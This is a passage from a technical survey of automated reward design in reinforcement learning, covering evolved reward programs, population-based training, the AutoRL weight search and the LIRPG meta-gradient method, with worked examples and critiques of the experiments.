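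The program puts 1 and H on the stack and subtracts, which leaves 1 − H. It then multiplies T by 0.04 and subtracts the result, so the reward is (1 − H) − 0.04T. The agent gets 1 point when it has just eaten and loses 0.04 when it is thirsty.

PushGP, the system that evolves Push programs, runs the usual evolutionary loop of scoring, selection and variation. To score a program, it samples several arrangements of food and water and places a new Q-learning agent in each, using the program's output as the reward. The program's fitness is the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, averaged over the arrangements.

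Mutation replaces a piece of a program with random code. If it changes 0.04 to 0.4 in the example, the penalty for thirst becomes ten times as large. If it deletes the 1, the first subtraction has only one input. Push skips instructions that lack enough inputs, so the program returns H − 0.04T, which rewards the agent for being hungry. The program still runs, but selection will soon remove it because its fitness is low. Crossover replaces a piece of one program with a piece of another, so a child can get its reward for eating from one parent and its penalty for thirst from the other. Niekum and colleagues' programs used only decimal numbers, which made them close to ordinary formulas.

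Walls make some arrangements of food and water much harder than others. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010), which used the same task, therefore compared all reward functions on the same sample of arrangements. Otherwise, a poor reward function could score well just because its agents were given easy arrangements.

When the programs received only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward outperformed the best reward from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search. Niekum explains that the exhaustive search tried only a coarse grid of values, whereas evolution could refine them. Adding the agent's x and y coordinates as inputs improved the reward slightly. Coordinates distinguish the corners, where food and water are always located, from other squares, although they can't be used to tell which corner has the food because that changes from life to life.

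Extra inputs also make the search larger. The search with the coordinates lagged behind the search without them until about the tenth generation, then overtook it. Niekum tried adding two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and these slowed progress relatively little. This is encouraging, but random numbers are easy to reject because a program that uses them adds noise to the reward. Inputs that often coincide with food but don't help the agent find it would be a harder test.

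Niekum and colleagues found a small but statistically significant improvement over the task's own reward in unchanging worlds, and larger gains when the world changed or agents had short lives. This is consistent with the theory that a substitute reward helps most when the agent has too little time to learn. The method was also slow. Dabney and Barto estimated that exhaustive or genetic search would take hours, while their gradient method took minutes to find a reward nearly as fit as the one from exhaustive search.

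Sheikh and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to agents with neural networks in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (LISR). They represented each reward as a small tree of operations, in which the agent's observations enter at the leaves, each branching point applies a simple function, and the root outputs the reward. For the walking robot, for example, a tree might multiply forward speed by the height of the torso. Each tree supplies the rewards for training a neural network, and the algorithm selects trees by how well their networks score on the task itself. On simulated robots, Atari games and other small video games, LISR did better than a widely used method that computes its rewards with a neural network.

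### Changing the reward while the agents train

PushGP starts a new agent for every program it tests. Population-based training avoids these restarts:

1. Start a population of agents with different reward weights and learning settings, and train them in parallel.
2. At intervals, compare the agents on the true objective.
3. Replace a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one, including its trained network, its reward weights and its settings.
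4. Change some of the copied weights and settings by a small random amount.
5. Continue training from that point and return to the comparison.

Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. Their agents played capture the flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*, where two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. The true objective was to win, but a match lasts thousands of steps and produces only one result. The game also reports events, such as picking up a flag, capturing it or tagging an opponent.

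Each of the 30 agents had its own weights for 13 such events and learned to maximise the weighted sum. The outer loop estimated the agents' chances of beating each other. If one agent was clearly weaker than another, it received the stronger agent's network, event weights and settings, and the program then raised or lowered a few of the copied event weights and settings by 20%. The trained agents won more often than strong human players. This is evidence that the whole system worked, but it doesn't show how much the event weights contributed, because the agents also had an unusual memory design and their learning settings evolved too.

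Training a population of 30 agents takes about as much computation as 30 separate runs, however often the weights change. If training restarted with every change, testing new weights 100 times for each agent would take 3,000 runs.

However, the result is harder to interpret. Each set of reward weights is applied to a network already trained with earlier weights, so a good score doesn't show that the final weights would work for an untrained agent, which may need different rewards from one that already plays well. Selection also favours rewards that improve performance before the next comparison over those that take longer to help.

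Researchers can also evolve learning settings without changing the reward. For example, *EvoRL* (Zheng et al., 2025) uses population-based training to tune PPO's settings over up to 500 rounds.

### Evolving weights in 2026

A reward that changes during training can also evolve when training restarts for each candidate, if each candidate is a complete schedule of weights. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) trained PPO agents in small grid worlds and added three bonuses to the task reward: one for actions that changed the agent's own state, one for reaching states it had rarely visited and one for being close to the goal. The search set each bonus's weight at five points in training, so a candidate consisted of 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms each ran for 15 generations, with an initial population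 of 12.

In the first task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. The evolved schedules scored between 0.672 and 0.744 on average, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. In the second task, which has two doors and an object to pick up, the best algorithm scored 0.902, compared with 0.871 for the task reward alone. Two other algorithms scored 0.266 because their agents failed completely in seven of ten runs.

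The gains are weak evidence, since scores typically varied by about 0.1 between runs and there were only ten runs per method. The failures probably come from the search itself, which trained every candidate with the same random seed and could therefore select schedules that suited only that seed. In the second task, later generations also never beat the best score from the initial random population.

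*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compares evolution directly with random search. The reward is based on four needs: to see a new view, pick something up, drop something, and open or close a door or box. Each need starts at 0.5, falls when its event happens and may grow again over time. The agent's reward at each step is the fall in the weighted sum of the squared needs. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief per event and a growth rate, for 12 numbers in total.

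The evolutionary method was CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Both methods tested 120 candidates on two tasks, with three training runs per task. Metoyer then retested the three best candidates from each method with ten new runs per task. The scores are success rates averaged over all of training.

| Search method | Scores of the best three during the search | Scores on retesting |
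|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

The retest reversed the ranking of the two methods. Metoyer suggests that CMA-ES had partly selected lucky runs, although this doesn't explain why the random candidates improved. Random search may have been enough because only a few choices mattered: positive weights for picking things up and opening doors, and no regrowth of either need. About one random candidate in 16 gets all of these right.

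In the final evaluation, the rewards selected by CMA-ES and random search did not differ reliably on the tasks used in the search. On a new task, the CMA-ES reward did better, with 0.457 against 0.298. One reward from each method is not enough to rank the methods, but the comparison shows why an evolutionary search over a dozen numbers should have random search as a baseline.

### What each form can express

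| Form of the reward | What it can express | Size of the search | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any weighting of features that a person chose beforehand | One number per weight, from 2 to 15 in the experiments above | High |
| Neural network | Almost any function of the observations | One number per connection, often thousands | Very low |
| Program or tree | Any formula that the available instructions can build | Grows exponentially with length | High if short |

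Weights are the easiest part of a reward to search, but searching over them can't add a feature the designer left out. Kanagawa and Doya's agents could never evolve a reward for being in corners, because their reward contained only food and movement. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of weights. With ten possible values per weight, two weights have 100 combinations and the 13 event weights in capture the flag have ten trillion.

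A reward network needs no hand-picked features, but it has far more parameters to set. For the humanoid robot, with its 348 observations, a network with a single layer of 64 units would have 22,401 parameters. If every candidate needs its own training run, random changes to so many parameters are unlikely to find a good reward in a reasonable time. Ackley and Littman could evolve networks because their agents were simple and a whole population lived and learned in the same simulation.

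Programs can combine observations in ways nobody planned, and short ones are readable. But with only 12 instructions to choose from, there are about 36 million possible programs as long as the Push example. Evolved programs also tend to accumulate code that does nothing, which makes them harder to read.

Readable rewards are easier to check. The reward that Metoyer selected with CMA-ES gives about 0.16 for the first pickup of an episode, 0.10 for the first opening or closing of a door or box, and 0.24 for the first drop. The high value for dropping seems questionable, because positive weights on dropping were associated with lower scores among the random candidates. An engineer can see this term and test the reward without it, which would be much harder if the same preference were spread over thousands of connections in a neural network.

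Random mutation makes most programs worse because it changes terms without regard to their meaning. *R^2E* (2026) instead uses a language model to recombine and mutate reward code.

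## AutoRL: choosing reward weights by training many agents

A simpler search keeps the reward formula fixed and looks only for good weights for its terms. In AutoRL, engineers still choose the terms, but a program finds the weights by training hundreds of agents. It treats the weights as hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that stay fixed while an agent trains.

*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) used the method to teach robots to drive through offices. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) tested the reward search on standard simulated bodies, including the humanoid.

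### The reward for driving to a goal

The wheeled navigation robot measures the distance to its surroundings along 64 laser beams spanning 220 degrees. Five times per second, the policy receives the last few measurements and the relative position of the goal, and chooses a forward speed and a turning speed. Chiang and colleagues trained the policy in 100-second episodes on a simulated office floor of 23 by 18 metres without moving obstacles.

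The robot learns two tasks. In point-to-point navigation, it has to reach a goal that may be around a corner but not several rooms away. The true objective is 1 if it gets there and 0 otherwise. In path following, the robot receives a chain of waypoints, and the true objective is the share of them that it reaches.

A robot that starts out moving at random seldom reaches a goal around a corner, so the true objective alone would be a sparse reward. For point-to-point navigation, Chiang and colleagues therefore wrote a reward with six terms, and AutoRL found the weights:

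| Term | Value at each step | Weight found |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | −0.446 |
| Distance to goal | Minus the distance in metres | 0.333 |
| Collision | 1 if the robot hits an obstacle, otherwise 0 | −0.120 |
| Turning | Minus the turning speed in radians per second | 0.153 |
| Clearance | Distance to the nearest obstacle in metres | 0.671 |
| Goal | 1 if the robot reaches the goal, otherwise 0 | 16.081 |

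The reward is the sum of the six values, each multiplied by its weight. A robot that is driving straight, 5 metres from the goal and 1 metre from the nearest wall, gets −0.446 − 1.665 + 0.671 = −1.44 points for that step.

Few engineers would have chosen these weights by hand. A collision subtracts only 0.12 points, about the same as being 36 centimetres farther from the goal for one step. The clearance term discourages the robot from approaching walls much more strongly than the collision penalty does, since an extra metre of clearance adds twice as much reward as being a metre closer to the goal.

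Three of the six weights also fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that the published algorithm draws from. The actual search must have used wider ranges, or the researchers rescaled the weights afterwards.

### First the reward, then the networks

AutoRL searches for the reward as follows:

1. Fix the sizes of the agent's neural networks. Pick sets of reward weights at random and train an agent from scratch on each, 100 agents at a time.
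2. When an agent finishes training, score it on the true objective and store the score with its weights and its policy.
3. Let an optimiser propose new weights on the basis of all the scores so far, and train a new agent from scratch on them.
4. After 1,000 trials, take the weights whose agent has the highest score.

Each trial trained a DDPG agent for 5 million steps. Chiang and colleagues point out that the number of agents training at once must be much smaller than the total, because the optimiser learns only from finished trials. If all 1,000 agents started together, the method would be random search.

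AutoRL then repeats the procedure with the reward fixed, this time searching for the sizes of the networks. DDPG trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. AutoRL keeps their depth constant and searches only over the number of units in each layer.

Chiang and colleagues search for reward weights and layer sizes separately because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. If each setting has ten possible values, the six reward weights have a million combinations and the seven layer sizes have ten million. A joint search would have ten trillion combinations, compared with 11 million in total for two separate searches.

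The network search maximises the total of the reward that the first search found, rather than the true objective. This measure would have been useless in the reward search, because every candidate has its own scale and doubling all the weights would double the score. Once the reward is fixed, the totals are comparable. They are also finer than a score of 0 or 1, since they distinguish a robot that stops just short of the goal from one that never leaves its starting position.

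However, the totals are still a proxy for reaching the goal. With the weights above, a robot parked 1.5 metres from the goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle earns about 0.4 points per step, or 198 points over the 500 steps of an episode, while the bonus for reaching the goal is only 16. If an episode ends at the goal, the network search could select agents that park in the open over agents that arrive. Nothing in the network search prevents this, although the final agents did reach their goals.

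The split also has a theoretical problem. Singh and colleagues showed that the best reward depends on the agent that learns from it, but AutoRL picks a reward for agents with one set of networks and then uses it to train agents with another.

On the training tasks, the final AutoRL agent for point-to-point navigation scored 0.90 on the true objective, compared with 0.54 for an agent with hand-tuned settings. For path following, the AutoRL agent scored 0.56, compared with 0.26 for the policy Chiang and colleagues call "non-shaped".

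These large gains come from the whole procedure, not just the reward, and the network search clearly contributed something. After the reward search, the best path-following agent still showed signs of catastrophic forgetting, but the best agent after both searches didn't. Catastrophic forgetting is a common fault of DDPG in which an agent loses skills it has already learned. The gap between the hand-tuned agents and AutoRL's was also much smaller in unseen buildings than in training.

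The path-following score has a further weakness, because AutoRL also searched for the spacing of the waypoints (it selected 1.82 metres) and for how close the robot must come for a waypoint to count as reached (0.37 metres). Chiang and colleagues argue that this gives the robot credit for what is feasible with its noisy sensors, and they saw good behaviour only after adding these numbers to the search. But both numbers are part of the formula for the true objective, so the objective changed during the search, and the search could in principle raise the score by making the test easier.

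### How evolutionary is AutoRL?

The two studies used different optimisers, and only the navigation study's was an evolutionary algorithm, although the 2019 study has "evolving" in its title. In a Google research blog post, *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*, Faust and Francis (2019) also call AutoRL an evolutionary automation layer and describe the 1,000 trials as 10 generations of 100 agents. Both studies used Vizier, Google's service for tuning settings whose effects can only be measured by trying them.

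The navigation study used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), as did Metoyer. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. After each round, it moves the centre towards the better candidates and widens the distribution in directions where they lie far from the old centre. In *Deliberate Practice* (2026), for example, a robot tries six settings of a skill per round, and the best three determine the next distribution.

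The covariance matrix in CMA-ES records which weights should change together. Suppose agents do well when the weights for distance and clearance are both high or both low, but badly when only one is high. The distribution of new candidates then stretches into a tilted ellipse, so most of them have both weights high or both low. Mutating each weight independently would miss this pattern. CMA-ES also needs only the ranking of the candidates, so the true objective need not be smooth.

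Faust and colleagues instead used Gaussian-process bandits, a form of Bayesian optimisation. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe such methods in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to all the trials so far. For any set of weights θ, a Gaussian process gives a predicted score μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ), which is small near weights already tested and large elsewhere.
2. Combine the two into a measure of how useful a trial would be. A standard choice is μ(θ) + κσ(θ), where κ sets how much the search values uncertainty.
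3. Run the next trial with the weights that maximise this measure, and update the model with the result.

Suppose the model predicts that one set of weights will make the humanoid walk 30 metres, give or take 2, and another 28 metres, give or take 6. With κ = 1, their values are 32 and 34, so the search tries the second set. If that set performs poorly, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search tries other weights. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a gambler faces the same choice between a machine that has paid well and one that might pay better.

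This method has no parents or offspring. It learns from failed trials as well as successful ones, since bad scores show which regions to avoid. Agents in both studies inherit nothing from each other, so the "population" is the set of agents trained so far. This lack of inheritance also distinguishes AutoRL from population-based training.

Later authors have mostly kept the evolutionary label. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) classifies both the 2019 study and Niekum and colleagues' genetic programming as evolutionary reward search. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) even classifies LIRPG as an evolutionary method, although LIRPG uses gradients.

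Neither study compares the two optimisers on rewards. *Improving CMA-ES Convergence Speed, Efficiency, and Reliability in Noisy Robot Optimization Problems* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tests a variant of CMA-ES that measures candidates for longer if they are hard to rank. In simulated problems, the variant was more efficient and more reliable than Bayesian optimisation when the relation between settings and scores was complex, but less efficient when the relation was simple. With only three or four weights to find, as in the 2019 study, Bayesian optimisation is a reasonable choice.

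### Ant, Walker, Humanoid Standup and Humanoid

In the 2019 study, Faust and colleagues dropped the network search and tested whether tuned rewards help with other learning algorithms and tasks. They used four simulated bodies: Ant, which walks on four legs; Walker, a pair of legs that moves in a vertical plane; Humanoid Standup, which has to get up from the ground; and Humanoid, which has to walk. They trained each with both SAC and PPO.

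The reward contained the same terms as the benchmark's standard reward. One term measures achievement, which is forward speed for the walking tasks and height for Humanoid Standup. The others are penalties for effort and impacts and a bonus for survival. Walker has no impact term, so AutoRL tuned three weights for Walker and four for each of the other bodies.

In one set of experiments, the true objective was a single measure of the task, either distance travelled or height reached. In the other, it was the benchmark's standard return with the original weights.

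The researchers chose height over a simple test of success because so few agents passed the test. An agent that stands up reaches about 1.4 metres, but the scores of most agents levelled off at around 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or to rise onto one knee. All of these agents would score 0 on a test of standing, so the optimiser could not tell which were better. In the navigation study, success alone was a usable objective because some of the goals were close and easy to reach.

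For each search, the researchers trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and scored each trained agent on 50 new episodes. They compared AutoRL with two baselines:

- Hand-tuned agents used the default settings of the learning algorithm.
- Hyperparameter-tuned agents used settings that Vizier had found, such as the learning rate and the discount factor.

AutoRL's own agents kept the default learning settings, so only the reward distinguished them from the hand-tuned agents.

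Both kinds of tuning beat the hand-tuned baseline. With SAC, AutoRL also beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks, but with PPO it did so only on Walker and Humanoid. This pattern held for both forms of the true objective.

AutoRL's gains on the simpler tasks were fairly small. On Humanoid with SAC, however, its agent travelled 489% farther than one trained with hyperparameter tuning, or almost six times as far. Faust and colleagues also report a 64% gain on Humanoid, apparently with PPO.

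Part of the 489% gain probably comes from the standard reward, which suits a distance objective poorly because its bonus for staying up outweighs its reward for speed. Tuning the learning rate can make an agent better at collecting this reward, but it can't change how the reward weighs speed against survival. In the reward that AutoRL found for this case, forward speed has a weight of 0.91 and survival only 0.06. The large gain is therefore good evidence that the standard weights suit this objective badly, but weaker evidence that reward tuning is generally more powerful than hyperparameter tuning.

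The experiments with the standard return avoid this problem, because the baselines train on the same reward used to evaluate them. AutoRL still beat them on all four tasks with SAC, even though its agents trained with different reward weights from those used in the evaluation. This agrees with the theory of optimal rewards.

Faust and colleagues also tested whether a simple objective can replace a weighted one. They selected some agents for distance or height and others for the standard return, then scored each group on the other's objective. The results were mostly similar, and on Humanoid the agents selected for distance went farthest. An engineer could therefore select for distance and let the search set the weights. The policies differed in style, and one humanoid selected for the standard return repeatedly got up and fell over.

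### Only the terms on the list

Like any search over weights, AutoRL can't add a reward term that the designers left out. In the 2019 study, the benchmark's engineers had already chosen the terms.

The method is slightly more flexible than a plain weighted sum, because a term can contain adjustable numbers. For path following, AutoRL also set the distance at which a robot counts as too close to an obstacle, choosing 53 centimetres. It therefore adjusted the shape of the term as well as its weight. But it couldn't have created a new term, such as one for the robot's speed near corners.

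Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, explain why a better optimiser won't remove the limit. Small numerical changes alter a reward program's constants but not its structure. Evolution strategies such as CMA-ES sample from a continuous space, whereas reward programs are discrete. A statistical model of the scores, like the Gaussian process in the 2019 study, would need many complete training runs before it could predict anything about new programs. Most of the more recent methods the paper lists use a language model to write the reward terms.

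The weights also stay the same throughout a trial. By contrast, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a method that adjusts reward weights while the robot learns, and tests it on a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot.

The reward is only one of the things engineers adjust to make a task learnable. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) criticises automated methods for concentrating on the reward and neglecting the agent's observations, actions and starting states. The researchers tested Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the code, on a four-legged robot. Eureka could design either the reward or the observations, but performance dropped sharply when it had to design both together. The navigation study also tuned some aspects of the observations, namely how many past measurements and waypoints the policy receives.

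### The best of a thousand agents

AutoRL reports the best score from up to 1,000 trials, so that score is partly luck. Suppose all 1,000 sets of weights were equally good, and scores were normally distributed across training runs with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best trial would then score about 0.96 on average, because the largest of 1,000 such scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A second agent trained with the winning weights would score 0.80 on average.

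The 50 evaluation episodes accurately measure how good one trained agent is, but not whether training again with the same weights would produce another good agent. Metoyer's retest shows how much this can matter.

AutoRL stores the policy of every agent, so an engineer who needs one good robot controller can use the best one, even if it did well by luck. But luck is a serious problem for claims about the reward, because a lucky agent makes its reward look better than it is.

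AutoRL's agents were selected from 1,000 candidates, while the hand-tuned agents went through no comparable selection, so comparing the two favours AutoRL. The comparison with the hyperparameter-tuned agents is fairer because they came from the same kind of search.

Faust and colleagues also ranked all the trials in each search by score. The reward search had produced more good agents than the hyperparameter search, so one lucky agent can't explain its advantage. However, the reward search had an easier job because it covered three or four numbers, while the hyperparameter search covered seven settings for SAC and eleven for PPO. With the same number of trials, the reward search could explore its smaller space more thoroughly. Some learning settings can also ruin training entirely, and each such trial lowers the hyperparameter search's results in the ranking.

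### Rewards and learning settings together

The 2019 study tuned either the reward or the learning settings, never both. Faust and colleagues concluded that tuning the reward might be the better choice when the budget is limited, and called for a closer analysis.

Dierkes and colleagues began with a simulated lunar lander. They varied one reward weight and one learning setting at a time, trying 100 values of each, and trained ten PPO agents for every combination. The best weight on distance to the landing pad depended strongly on the learning settings. The best weight on tilting hardly depended on them and was mostly close to zero.

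They then compared separate and joint tuning on the lander, an ant, a humanoid and a robot arm that wipes a table. The optimiser was DEHB, an evolutionary method that gives most candidates only a short training run and trains the promising ones for longer. It scored every candidate on the average of three training runs. Dierkes and colleagues repeated each search five times and retrained every winner ten times with new random seeds, which largely removes the advantage of a lucky run. These are the median scores for distance in three of the cases:

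| What the search tuned | Ant, PPO | Humanoid, PPO | Humanoid, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,785 | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights | 6,706 | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Learning settings | 8,111 | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 8,049 | 5,433 | 6,033 |
| Learning settings, with random reward weights | 8,013 | 5,112 | 5,913 |

On the humanoid, tuning both the reward and the learning settings was clearly better than tuning either alone. Tuning only the reward beat tuning only the learning settings in two of the seven combinations of task and learner (the lander and the humanoid with SAC). Dierkes and colleagues see no clear pattern in which of the two matters more, so the 2019 conclusion doesn't hold in general.

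Faust and colleagues also found their gain of 489% on the humanoid with SAC, whereas here the tuned reward beat the tuned learning settings by only 8%. The experiments used different simulators and search methods, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that the size of the 2019 gain depended heavily on its baseline.

In the variant in the last row of the table, the optimiser chose the learning settings while the program drew new reward weights at random for every candidate. The winning candidates still came within 6% of full joint tuning in all three cases. Many different weights seem to work well enough if the learning settings suit them, which is a reason for caution in any reward search.

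SAC raises another difficulty, because halving all the reward weights has the same effect as doubling its bonus for random behaviour. A search over weights can therefore change how much the agent explores without changing which behaviour earns the most reward. Dierkes and colleagues treated the overall reward scale as a separate setting when training the ant and the humanoid with SAC, but Faust and colleagues did not separate it from the weights. Their version of SAC adjusted the bonus automatically, which should have weakened the effect, and their PPO agents rescaled rewards by default. This difference may partly explain why AutoRL's advantage was more consistent with SAC than with PPO.

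### Where the surveys place AutoRL

Surveys classify AutoRL by what it changes rather than how it searches. Parker-Holder and colleagues, including Faust, discuss the 2019 study under environment design, in the same passage on reward functions as LIRPG. They conclude from the study that reward search helps more on harder tasks, that simple objectives work about as well as hand-tuned ones, and that reward search is more likely than hyperparameter search to find better policies if the learning settings are already reasonable. The results of Dierkes and colleagues show why this last condition is needed.

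Refaei Afshar and colleagues classify both studies as reward shaping, which is accurate in the broad sense, although AutoRL's rewards aren't potential-based. AutoRL tunes the reward once and then searches for the size of the networks, but their summary of the navigation study incorrectly describes it as alternating between tuning the reward and training networks of a fixed size.

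## LIRPG: learning an intrinsic reward by gradient during training

AutoRL trained up to 1,000 agents to set a few reward weights, whereas a gradient method needs only one training run. It estimates from the agent's experience how a small change to each reward parameter would affect performance, then adjusts all the parameters at once. The reward can therefore be a neural network with thousands of parameters.

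*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), which learns an intrinsic reward by gradient during training. The method builds on earlier work on agents that plan.

### Gradients through a planner

A planning agent uses a fixed calculation to turn its reward function into behaviour. It looks some number of steps ahead in its model of the world, adds up the discounted rewards along each route, and scores each action by the best route that starts with it. In PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), which Sorg and colleagues introduced in 2010, the agent then picks an action at random, with a strong preference for high scores. This makes the probability of each action differentiable with respect to the reward's weights almost everywhere.

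Suppose one term of the reward is a weight times a measure of how long ago the agent last tried an action. Along a planned route of three steps, the measure is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.98. With γ = 0.95, the discounted total is 0.9 + 0.475 + 0.884 = 2.26, so raising the weight by 0.01 raises the route's score by about 0.023. If other routes gain less, the agent becomes slightly more likely to take this one.

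PGRD combines this derivative with the ordinary policy gradient for the true objective. When the agent eats a worm, PGRD shifts the reward weights to make the agent's recent actions more likely. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the weights settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum. If the agent doesn't look ahead, an action's score is just its reward, and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method.

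The researchers tested PGRD in the worm corridors, first with the worm in view. Again, an agent that planned far enough ahead gained nothing from a different reward, but agents at every shallower planning depth benefited. When the reward had a separate adjustable parameter for each pair of observation and action, agents of all depths approached the best possible score. When it had just four weights, agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached that score sooner, but those that planned less never reached it.

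In another test, the agents' model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning then took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) extended PGRD to Atari games. The planner, UCT, used the game emulator to simulate 100 possible continuations of 100 frames each before every decision. A neural network took the screen as input and added a bonus to the game score for each action. The original PGRD was unstable with a network this large because its gradient estimates were too noisy. Subtracting the average reward from each reward reduced the noise enough for training to work.

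The learned bonus significantly improved the planner's score on 18 of 25 games, and on four of them the score rose more than tenfold. In *Q\*bert*, for example, a player who steps off the pyramid loses a life only many frames later. The network learned to penalise the step, so the planner no longer had to search far enough ahead to reach the loss.

The bonus also slowed each decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues gave the plain planner similar extra time to look either twice as far ahead or at twice as many continuations. The planner with the learned bonus still beat the better of these two versions on 15 of the 18 games. This test is fairer than most in this field because it accounts for the computation the reward uses during play, though not for learning the reward, which took up to 5,000 games or a million steps.

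In these Atari experiments, only the reward bonus was learned. The planner recalculates its behaviour from the reward at every decision, so changes to the reward take effect immediately. In a learning agent, the reward affects behaviour only by changing the policy's weights, and those changes persist. A gradient method for such an agent therefore has to differentiate through the learning step.

### The derivation

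LIRPG trains a policy network with weights θ alongside an intrinsic reward network with weights η, which outputs a number u(s, a; η) for each state and action. The policy learns from the extrinsic reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward, where λ is a fixed number the researcher chooses. The reward network learns from the extrinsic reward alone.

After an episode, let Gₜ be the discounted extrinsic reward from step t onward, and write uₜ for the intrinsic reward at step t. The combined return from step t is

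Mₜ = Gₜ + λ(uₜ + γuₜ₊₁ + γ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

The policy takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on this combined return, with step size α:

θ′ = θ + α Σₜ Mₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Now let J be the expected extrinsic return, which is the true objective here. The intrinsic reward can affect J only through the new weights θ′, so the chain rule gives the meta-gradient as a product:

∇η J = ∇θ′ J · ∇η θ′

The factor ∇θ′ J measures how the extrinsic return would change if the new policy weights were slightly different. The factor ∇η θ′ measures how the new policy weights would have differed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different. To calculate it, LIRPG differentiates the policy step with respect to η. It treats the old weights θ as constants, and the extrinsic returns Gₜ do not contain η, so only the intrinsic part remains:

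∇η θ′ = αλ Σₜ Uₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where Uₜ = ∇η uₜ + γ∇η uₜ₊₁ + γ²∇η uₜ₊₂ + …

Multiplying the two factors shows what LIRPG does with each action:

∇η J = αλ Σₜ [ ∇θ′ J · ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ] Uₜ

The bracket is a single number for each step. It is positive if slightly increasing the probability of aₜ would raise the extrinsic return. In that case, LIRPG raises the intrinsic reward at step t and, with discounting, at later steps. If the bracket is negative, LIRPG lowers these rewards.

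The remaining factor is ∇θ′ J. Strictly, estimating it requires a new episode played with the new policy, so each round would need two episodes. Zheng and colleagues save the second one by reusing the first and correcting for the change of policy, a technique called importance sampling:

∇θ′ J ≈ Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ′ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ′) / π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Dividing by the old probability corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions, but the formula doesn't correct for the different states the new policy would visit. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, note that many methods use partial corrections like this because full ones are very noisy, and that partial corrections can bias the result.

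Finally, LIRPG updates the reward network's weights from η to η + β∇η J, where β is the step size. The agent then continues with both new sets of weights, so the inner and outer loops alternate within a single training run.

The derivation does not restrict the form of the intrinsic reward, but a potential-based one would be of little use. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make individual estimates noisier. Shaping subtracts the same potential from the return of every action in a state, so its effects on the action probabilities average out to zero.

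### A worked example with one step

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between actions A and B. The policy has a single weight θ and picks A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 both actions have probability 0.5. The intrinsic reward is η for A and always 0 for B, and η starts at 0. Both α and λ are 1. The agent picks A and receives an extrinsic reward of 1.

1. Policy step: the combined return is 1 + 0 = 1. The derivative of log σ(θ) is 1 − σ(θ) = 0.5, so θ′ = 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The probability of A is now 0.62.
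2. Effect of the intrinsic reward on the policy: if η had been 0.01 higher, the return would have been 1.01 and θ′ would have been 0.505. So ∇η θ′ = 0.5.
3. Effect of the policy on the extrinsic return: at θ′ = 0.5, the slope of σ is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.235. Dividing by the old probability of 0.5 gives ∇θ′ J ≈ 0.47.
4. Meta-gradient: 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 0.235.

The meta-gradient is positive, so LIRPG raises the intrinsic reward for A. If A had earned −1, the same calculation would have given −0.235. With only one step, the learned reward just repeats information from the extrinsic reward. It becomes more useful when the extrinsic reward is delayed.

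### The same example with a delayed reward

Now let the agent choose between A and B twice, with a separate policy weight and a separate intrinsic reward for A at each step. It picks A both times and receives an extrinsic reward of 1 only at the end. With γ = 1, the results are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward | 0 | 1 |
| Extrinsic return from this step on | 1 | 1 |
| New policy weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
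| Estimated effect of that weight on J | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Meta-gradient for the intrinsic reward of A | 0.235 | 0.47 |

The first action earned no extrinsic reward, but LIRPG now gives it an intrinsic reward. The meta-gradient is twice as large at step 2 as at step 1 because an intrinsic reward at step 2 counts towards the returns of both actions.

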